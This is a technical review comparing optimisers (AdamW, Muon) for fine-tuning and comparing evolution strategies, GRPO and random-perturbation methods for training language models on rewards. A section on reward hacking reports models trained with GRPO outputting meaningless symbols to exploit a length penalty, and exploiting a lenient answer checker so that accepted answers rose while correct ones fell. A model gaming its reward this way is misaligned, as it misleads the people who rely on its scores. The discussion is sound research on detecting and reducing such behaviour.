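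Four teams have examined this question: Liu and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*; and Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. All four pretrained their own models with each optimiser, and three also fine-tuned open models.

| Study | Own models | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning of own models | Main measure | Largest open model |
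|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 124 million weights | OpenWebText | Maths, code, instructions | Loss on old and new data | 7 billion weights |
| Qu and colleagues | 561 million | 11 billion tokens | Wikipedia text | Loss on new data | 13 billion |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 24 or 193 billion tokens | A broad mixture of tasks | Six benchmarks | 14 billion |
| Li and colleagues | 30 to 600 million | 0.15 to 154 billion tokens | Maths, instructions, music | Loss on old and new data | None |

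### Whether matching optimisers reduces forgetting

A larger step size in fine-tuning usually makes a model learn more and forget more, so a single run is weak evidence of which optimiser is better. Liu and colleagues therefore tried many step sizes and saved models at several points during training. For each optimiser, they plotted a frontier of the least forgetting achieved at each amount of learning. On all three tasks, GPT-2 had a better frontier when it was fine-tuned with the same optimiser used to pretrain it, whether that was AdamW or Muon.

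Liu and colleagues repeated the test on maths with Llama 2-7B, an open seven-billion-weight model pretrained with AdamW. Fine-tuning with AdamW again gave a better frontier than Muon. They had no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size for the opposite test.

Their explanation is that an optimiser's updates suit the kind of activity it produced in pretraining. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the new task's loss falls fastest when the weights move in the direction (1, 2). Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, moves them by (1, 1). Muon moves them in the direction (1, 2) because there is only one output, and a move of (0.6, 1.2) gives the same first-order improvement as sign descent's move. The table shows the largest change that each update can cause in the layer's output for old text.

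| Activity from old text | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| One unit active at a time, with activity 1 | **1** | 1.2 |
| Any pattern of Euclidean length 1 | 1.41 | **1.34** |

AdamW's concentrated activity is closer to the first row, where sign descent does less damage, and Muon's is closer to the second. But forgetting depends on the average change rather than the largest. If each unit in the first row is active half the time, the average squared change is 1 for sign descent and 0.9 for Muon, so sign descent does more damage on average. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that the average change is comparable to the largest possible change, and the explanation depends on that assumption.

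To measure forgetting, Zhao and colleagues took their 1.2-billion-weight models after 24 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuned them on Tulu 3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers. They used the same step size for every combination. The table shows how much the loss on pretraining text rose.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning with AdamW | Fine-tuning with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.73 |
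| Muon | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining reduces forgetting, but only after subtracting each optimiser's average effect. Without this adjustment, AdamW caused slightly less forgetting than Muon, even in the Muon-pretrained model. Because the step size was fixed, the table also does not show which optimiser caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

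Li and colleagues compared frontiers using about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. AdamW was consistently better for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, while neither optimiser was consistently better for Muon-pretrained ones. The evidence is therefore fairly strong, at these model sizes, that AdamW-pretrained models forget less when fine-tuned with AdamW. It remains disputed whether Muon-pretrained models benefit from Muon in the same way.

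### Whether switching lowers final performance

Qu and colleagues found that switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning gave slightly worse results, whether the switch was from Muon to Adam or from Adam to Muon. They pretrained two 561-million-weight models to a similar standard, one with each optimiser, then fine-tuned them on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The Muon-pretrained model reached 14.38 with Muon and 14.84 with Adam. The Adam-pretrained model reached 14.95 with Adam and 15.13 with Muon. Switching therefore raised perplexity by 3.2% and 1.2%, even after they tuned the step size separately. Switching also lowered the best step size, which suggests that the mismatched models were more sensitive to large updates.

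The penalty was larger for Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on 100,000 maths examples. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The model's average score on commonsense questions fell from 63.5% before fine-tuning to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. The model therefore learned less maths and forgot more with Muon. On other tasks the difference in learning was small or absent.

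Zhao and colleagues tested for a mismatch penalty differently. At each training step, they used Muon with probability $p$ and AdamW otherwise. They tried seven values of $p$ from 0 to 1 in pretraining and the same seven in fine-tuning, for 49 combinations. They then subtracted the average effect of each pretraining mixture and each fine-tuning mixture from the benchmark scores. If matching helped, the matched combinations should have scored higher than expected from these averages.

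The remaining differences for matched combinations ranged from −0.6 to 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. Using more Muon in fine-tuning generally raised the scores, whatever the pretraining optimiser. But all 49 combinations started from models pretrained on 24 billion tokens, and results look different for models pretrained on eight times as much data.

| Pretraining optimiser and tokens | Score after AdamW | Score after Muon | Gain from Muon |
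|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion | 15.8 | 17.2 | 1.4 |
| Muon, 24 billion | 17.0 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
| Muon, 193 billion | 24.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 |

With 24 billion pretraining tokens, Muon's advantage in fine-tuning hardly depended on the pretraining optimiser. With 193 billion, Muon had a 2.9-point advantage when fine-tuning the Muon-pretrained model but none when fine-tuning the AdamW-pretrained one. The standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the difference, though a second pair of pretrained models might give another result. These figures weaken Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that developers can choose the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers largely independently, although switching to Muon to fine-tune an AdamW-pretrained model still did not lower its score.

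They also fine-tuned six open, AdamW-pretrained models with up to 14 billion weights. Muon had the higher average score in five of them. The gain was 3.0 points for Llama 2-7B but less than one point for each Qwen model. At 14 billion weights, the scores were almost equal (78.40 and 78.34). Reinforcement learning on maths also showed no clear difference between the optimisers.

Qu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reached opposite results with the same base model, Llama 2-7B, even on the same maths test, GSM8K. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Muon scored 52.3% on this test and AdamW 50.4%. The training data may explain the disagreement, because Qu and colleagues used only maths examples for this test and Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture. Tuning may also explain it, since Qu and colleagues chose a step size for each optimiser, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the same step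 size for both on each open model. Neither study tests these explanations separately.

Zhao and colleagues did find a sign that tuning matters when they continued pretraining their own models on the original kind of text. Matched optimisers did slightly better than expected when all combinations used the same step size, but they report that this advantage vanished after tuning. The advantage was less than 0.001 in a loss of about 2.6, so it is weak evidence that tuning explains the larger penalties in other experiments.

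### How LoRA reduces the penalty

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + cBA$$

where $c$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W_0$ has 1,536 rows and columns and the rank of the update is at most 8, LoRA trains 24,576 weights instead of about 2.4 million. Qu and colleagues expected this restriction to reduce the cost of a mismatch by limiting how far fine-tuning can disturb the pretrained weights.

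On WikiText-2, LoRA reduced the gap between optimisers by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. The gap for the Adam-pretrained model shrank mainly because LoRA worsened perplexity more with Adam (from 14.95 to 15.18) than with Muon (from 15.13 to 15.23). On Llama 2-7B, both optimisers scored about 59.6% in maths with LoRA, which was better than full fine-tuning with Muon but worse than full fine-tuning with Adam. When Qu and colleagues raised the LoRA rank on the maths task, Muon's results eventually fell while Adam's kept improving, which supports their explanation.

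LoRA can narrow the gap between AdamW and Muon, but it does not necessarily give the best balance between learning and forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA model in their GPT-2 tests, some fully fine-tuned model had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Earlier work suggested that LoRA forgets less, but it compared the methods at only one step size each. Full fine-tuning can also forget less, while learning less, when the step size is smaller.

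### How the amount of pretraining changes the comparison

Li and colleagues tested which pretraining optimiser produces the better model to fine-tune. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and compared the frontiers after fine-tuning on four datasets. Muon models had the better frontier when pretraining data were limited, but AdamW models overtook them with enough data, even though the Muon models still had the lower pretraining loss. AdamW models also overtook Muon models when Li and colleagues chose pretraining settings for the best frontier instead of the lowest loss.

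On StackMathQA, a set of maths questions and answers, AdamW took the lead at 320 tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights, but at only 10 tokens per weight for models with 600 million. The total number of tokens changed much less, from 9.6 billion to 6 billion. Li and colleagues found that as models grew, Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrank and its extra forgetting increased.

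They trace the reversal to a property of the model's scores for each possible next word, called logits. The margin-to-spread ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{correct logit} - \text{mean of wrong logits}}{\text{standard deviation of wrong logits}}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 4 and the three wrong ones are −1, 0 and 1. The gap between the correct logit and the mean wrong logit, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong logits, is 4.9. Changing the wrong logits to −3, 0 and 1.11 lowers this ratio to 2.7 but leaves the loss almost unchanged. Two models can therefore have nearly the same pretraining loss but different ratios.

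Muon models had a higher ratio than AdamW models with little data and a lower one with more, in line with the fine-tuning results. Across 72 pretrained models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of weight noise a model could tolerate. Li and colleagues also studied a simple linear memory that stores random pairs of vectors. They proved that, with enough data, one update of gradient descent gives a higher ratio than one update of Muon, and that this advantage grows as the data increase. In simulations of longer training, Muon had a higher ratio than gradient descent with little data and a lower one with more. The proof and these simulations compare Muon with gradient descent rather than AdamW. The ratio is a plausible explanation for the differences in forgetting, but Li and colleagues did not test whether changing it directly changes forgetting.

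Liu and colleagues also found that Muon could lose its lead during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-2 pretrained with Muon had a loss of 3.20 on maths text, compared with 3.51 for the one pretrained with AdamW. When each model was fine-tuned with the same optimiser used to pretrain it, Muon's frontier was slightly worse on maths, slightly better on code and clearly better on general instructions.

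They suggest that Muon memorises examples before it has fully learned the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with its tokens shuffled. Given 128 tokens of a training text, the Muon model reproduced the next eight in 44.8% of normal cases and 12.2% of shuffled ones. The AdamW model did so in 49.8% of normal cases and 7.0% of shuffled ones. This fits their explanation, but the experiment did not include maths fine-tuning.

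The sharpest remaining conflict is between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on 20 or 160 tokens per weight, beyond the point where AdamW overtook Muon in Li and colleagues' 600-million-weight models. Yet the Muon-pretrained models scored higher on average with both fine-tuning optimisers, and those pretrained on 24 billion tokens also forgot less.

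The different measures may explain part of this, since a benchmark score can improve even when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The pretraining data may matter too. Zhao and colleagues included code and mathematical text, so their fine-tuning tasks were probably closer to what the models had already seen. Li and colleagues pretrained only on general web text, and they do not necessarily expect the reversal when fine-tuning resembles pretraining. Measuring frontiers for Zhao and colleagues' models on Li and colleagues' datasets would help test these explanations.

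## Evolution strategies, reinforcement learning and random search on language models

Developers often train language models on scores alone, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning usually does this with gradients, while evolution strategies (ES) need only the scores. The two methods can reach similar accuracy while changing the weights in very different ways.

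### Two ways to learn from scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. It repeats these steps for a batch of questions:

1. The model writes $K$ answers to each question, choosing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $R_i$.
3. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the $K$ answers from $R_i$ and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i$.
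4. A gradient step makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

To keep each update small, step 4 maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\big)$$

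where $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $c=0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for a good answer once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Some versions also add a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the KL divergence from the original model. This measures how far apart two models' word probabilities are, and it is zero if they are identical. GRPO supplies the gradient, and an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW moves the weights.

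ES puts the randomness in the weights instead of the words. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of models with up to eight billion of them. In each round they made $N=30$ noisy copies of the model, scored them and updated the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $Z_i$ is the copy's reward after subtracting the average of the 30 rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. This update uses the gradient estimate described earlier, with rescaled rewards and without Adam. Each copy always generated its most likely next word, so the rewards differed only because of the noise in the weights.

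### The Countdown results

Thirty copies seemed far too few, because earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with only a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared it with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the seven models they tested.

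| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of scored training examples. ES used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement-learning methods had their step size and KL penalty tuned for each model.

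The smallest model shows one weakness of GRPO. If a model answers 0.1% of questions correctly, a group of 30 answers contains a correct one only about 3% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids this problem because adding noise to the weights can produce a better model, from which the search can continue.

### Whether ES exploits flawed rewards less

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to this than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer briefly, with a penalty equal to the difference in length between its answer and the shortest correct one. The reward did not depend on the answer's content, so a model asked to name a primary colour would earn as much for three arbitrary symbols as for "Red".

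GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense when $\beta$ was 0 or 0.01, but not at the two higher values reported. ES never did, even without a KL penalty. In runs with similar rewards (0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO), the ES model stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.81 compared with 1.59 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO chooses words at random, so it may produce a symbol that earns a high reward, which training then reinforces. ES instead maximises the average reward of many noisy copies of the model, so it avoids a trick that works only at very precise weights. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1 but works in only 60% of copies, while honest answers earn 0.9 and work in 95%. If the other copies earn nothing, the trick averages 0.60 and honest answers average 0.86, so ES favours honest answers. But a trick that also worked in 95% of copies would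 average 0.95, and ES would favour it.

ES should therefore resist only fragile tricks. The evidence for even this comes from one model and one reward, with four runs per setting, and there seems to be no independent test yet. A good test would be to repeat an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) with ES, to see whether ES's advantage extends to a flaw that is easy to exploit. The original experiment used GRPO to train models with an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

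### Similar accuracy on four tasks

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared ES with GRPO on Qwen3-4B, a newer model with about four billion weights. Both methods used 200 training questions per task, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on each task separately.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
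|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Maths | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Here, ES has almost none of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found on Countdown. It also used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300.

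ES and GRPO match less closely in accuracy than they appear to in the table. Hoy and colleagues also trained models on the four tasks in turn, with three seeds. After the chemistry stage, average chemistry accuracy was 74.9% for ES and 64.5% for GRPO, and GRPO's results had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The untrained model scored 61.4% on maths in the ES runs and 66.2% in the GRPO runs, so differences of a few points between the methods may come from the evaluation.

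Two models can also be equally accurate on a single attempt but differ in the range of answers they give. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the questions, while another has a 50% chance of solving each question on any attempt. Both score 50% with one attempt, but with two attempts the first still solves 50% while the second solves 75%. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that ES gives broader coverage of this kind than GRPO. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also presents ES as a way to improve coverage, and compares it with reinforcement learning on maths problems.

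### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved the weights about 100 times as far as GRPO did. The table gives the Euclidean distance from the original weights as they trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps per task. The last column comes from the formula derived below.

| After training on | GRPO | ES | ES divided by GRPO | Predicted for ES |
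|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.00 | 87.28 | 87 | 86.8 |
| Maths | 1.15 | 122.76 | 107 | 122.8 |
| Chemistry | 1.65 | 149.99 | 91 | 150.4 |
| BoolQ | 1.84 | 173.00 | 94 | 173.7 |

To derive the formula, suppose that the reward does not depend on the weights at all and the scores differ only by chance. Each weight then changes by $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i Z_i\epsilon_i$, where the $\epsilon_i$ are independent and have a variance of one. The squares of the $N$ rescaled rewards add up to $N$, so the variance of the change is $\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\times N = \frac{\alpha^2}{N}$. Adding this up over $T$ independent steps and $d$ weights gives an expected squared distance of

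$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

For Countdown, $\alpha$ was 0.00075, $d$ was 4,022,468,096, $T$ was 100 and $N$ was 30. These values give a squared distance of about 7,542 and a distance of about 86.8, within 1% of the measured 87.28.

The formula doesn't depend on the task, so a model trained on random scores should move just as far. The formula also implies that a single ES step moves the weights by about 8.7, more than four times as far as GRPO moved them over all four tasks.

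ES still learns because its useful movement is consistent. If the reward rises steadily in one direction, the average ES step points that way and is at most $\alpha$ long, so 100 steps add up to at most 0.075. Random movement in that direction is typically only about 0.0014, because most of it is spread over four billion other directions. The useful movement can be less than a thousandth of the total distance and still clearly exceed the random movement in that direction.

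The changes made by ES and GRPO are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to random movement on top of a useful change that both methods share, but random movement does not seem to explain all of it. If ES had made GRPO's entire change and also moved 87 times that distance at random, the cosine would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured value implies that ES moved less than 1% as far in GRPO's direction as GRPO did. Either the two methods improved accuracy through largely different changes, or most of GRPO's movement was unnecessary too.

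GRPO also left far more of the weights nearly unchanged than ES did. After training on Countdown, 88% of the weights had moved by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 3.8% under ES. ES spread its changes over many more directions, with an average stable rank of 1,100, compared with 60 for GRPO.

Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. They tested three intermediate points, and accuracy on the trained tasks stayed close to or above the level expected from the two endpoints. This fits the random-walk explanation, because most of the line runs in directions that hardly affect these tasks. As with the paths between AdamW and Muon models, the lack of a barrier does not show that the models behave alike on other tasks.

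### Why the extra movement can affect other tasks

Noise that harms the current task lowers a copy's reward, so ES tends to correct it, but nothing corrects harm to other abilities, because those abilities do not affect the reward.

For example, suppose 100,000 directions have no effect on the current task, but another task's loss has a curvature of 1 along each of them. After 100 steps, the variance of the movement in each direction is $\alpha^2T/N$, or about 0.0000019. This is tiny, but the other task's loss rises by half the variance summed over all 100,000 directions, which is about 0.09. The rise keeps growing as long as training continues, and reaches about 0.28 after 300 steps.

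Hoy and colleagues found this kind of forgetting in two of their tests. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Between the end of the Countdown stage and the end of training, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% with ES and rose from 69.2% to 70.5% with GRPO. In a single run with Llama 3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

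Other results were more favourable to ES. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the ES-trained model gained 2.2 points while the GRPO-trained model lost 1.3. IFEval has only 541 questions, so chance could explain changes of this size. Training with ES on Countdown and maths also raised chemistry accuracy from about 63% to 69% before any chemistry training.

These results help to reconcile two earlier findings. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did, while *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that ES caused significant forgetting. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, training on Countdown with ES changed the model's outputs on that task less than training with GRPO, with a KL divergence of 0.21 compared with 0.38. Over the whole sequence, ES changed outputs on the other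 tasks 53% as much, on average, as on the task in training, compared with 23% for GRPO. These ratios varied so much between the three seeds that the difference is uncertain.

### How much of the contrast comes from the optimiser

ES and GRPO differ in their objectives as well as in how they move the weights. ES maximises the average reward of noisy copies of the model that always choose the most likely word, while GRPO maximises the reward of words sampled from one model. This may explain the difference in reward hacking, but not most of the difference in how far the weights move, because the random-walk formula holds even when the reward is constant.

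The source of the training data is another possible cause. Hoy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Howard Chen and others that GRPO may forget little because it learns from answers the current model has written (on-policy data), rather than because of its KL penalty. But ES also learns only from answers written by slightly altered copies of the current model, so on-policy data is not enough to prevent forgetting, though it may still help GRPO.

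The factor of 100 applies to ES at one setting and budget, because the balance between useful and random movement depends heavily on the step size $\alpha$ and the number of copies $N$. With a steady slope, useful movement grows in proportion to $\alpha T$, and random movement in proportion to $\alpha\sqrt{T/N}$. Cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps would keep the useful movement the same and reduce the random movement by a factor of about 3.2, but would take ten times the compute. Using about 226,000 copies instead of 30 would reduce the Countdown distance from 87 to 1 in the same number of steps. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, mention a version of ES that can use hundreds of thousands of copies.

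GRPO's low forgetting may also depend on how little it moves the model. Hoy and colleagues moved models further along the directions that each method had found. Over the same distance, GRPO's direction harmed general abilities more than ES's direction or a random one. ES's direction did about as much harm as a random one, which suggests that ES's random walk causes much of its forgetting.

Gradient updates also appear to be better directed, as well as smaller, at least in one study that trained few weights. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) compares GRPO with CMA-ES, a form of ES that adapts the shape of its noise, on models that control robots. It holds the size of the weight change fixed and varies the number of trainable weights up to 384. As that number grew, GRPO achieved more of the intended style of movement. GRPO's updates at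 different numbers of weights also pointed in more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for CMA-ES.

At the settings used so far, the distance and much of the forgetting therefore seem to come from how ES estimates its updates. A fairer test of the optimiser would use the same objective, AdamW settings and amount of computation for both methods, then compare forgetting at equal accuracy.

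### Random changes followed by a vote

After 100 steps, ES has moved a typical weight in Qwen3-4B by about 0.0014 at random. Large pretrained models tolerate random changes of this size well, and some changes even improve them. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Add random noise to the pretrained weights to make up to 5,000 different models.
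2. Score each model on a small set of examples from the task.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Answer each new question by majority vote among them.

RandOpt never builds on an earlier success, so it doesn't follow a path through the loss landscape. With the same amount of training computation, it still mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on maths, programming, writing and chemistry tasks, in models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

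RandOpt depends on pretraining. Drawing all the weights at random, as in guess-and-check, would practically never produce a working language model. When RandOpt started from untrained weights, it scored close to zero on Countdown. It did not help GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and gave only small gains at 0.5 billion. Its accuracy rose rapidly from about 1.5 billion weights. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve a task grows with model size. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, since changes that helped one task tended to harm others.

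Some of RandOpt's gain is superficial. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 86.7% on GSM8K, a school maths test. On 19.0% of the questions, RandOpt only fixed the format of an answer the original model had already got right, and on another 12.3% it corrected a wrong answer. Much of GRPO's gain also came from fixing the format.

Voting can also improve accuracy. If 51 models each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. In the main comparison, RandOpt used 50 votes per question, while PPO and GRPO used one answer. When Gan and Isola added voting to PPO, GRPO and ES on Countdown with a seven-billion-weight model, accuracy rose to about 79% for all three.

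RandOpt is much weaker without voting. Cendra and colleagues used it to choose from 1,000 altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B. On Countdown, the original model scored 15.5%, the best single copy 18.9% and a vote among the best 20 copies 50.1%. A copy can also score best on the selection examples by luck. On MATH-500, a harder maths test, the chosen copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 63.3% on the selection examples, compared with 58.0% for the original model, but on new questions they scored 39.8% and the original scored 41.0%.

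### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that similar gains are possible without changing the weights. They froze the model and altered only its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word. Each of 1,000 variants had its own random bias, a fixed set of numbers added to the logits at every step. One variant might slightly favour "therefore", for example, and another "so". They selected the best 50 variants and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

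They also tested plain voting, in which the unaltered model answers each question 50 times, choosing its words by random sampling. The table shows accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B, an open model. RandOpt chose from 5,000 altered models.

| Task | Original, one answer | RandOpt | Random biases | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
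| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Plain voting explains most of RandOpt's gain on the maths tasks. Dufour and colleagues compared random biases with RandOpt, using the same number of variants for each, and found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Random biases did better in three reasoning cases, and RandOpt did better in three non-reasoning cases.

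The selection step matters more for weaker models, which give too many bad answers for an unfiltered vote to work as well. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, plain voting reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for RandOpt.

This reply weakens the claim that RandOpt succeeds because specialists lie near the pretrained weights. It does not rule out that such specialists exist, and Dufour and colleagues tested only language models with up to seven billion weights. It also does not explain the gains from ES and GRPO in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, which used one answer from one model.

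Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest why such different methods can all work. They trained only one vector per layer and added it to the model's hidden activity in the same way for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as LoRA's 74.5%. They argue that the models already had the necessary abilities and training only had to activate them.

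Tasks that require new information may separate the methods more clearly. Gröger and colleagues found that the part of LoRA's change common to all inputs kept 85% of the gain on ordinary tasks, but 74% when the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or lookup table. Suppose a cipher replaces each of 26 letters with another, and each randomly changed model has a one in 26 chance of getting each letter right. The best of 5,000 such models would typically get about six letters right. RandOpt samples only one round of changes, whereas gradient descent could learn the remaining letters one at a time and ES could build up small improvements over many rounds.
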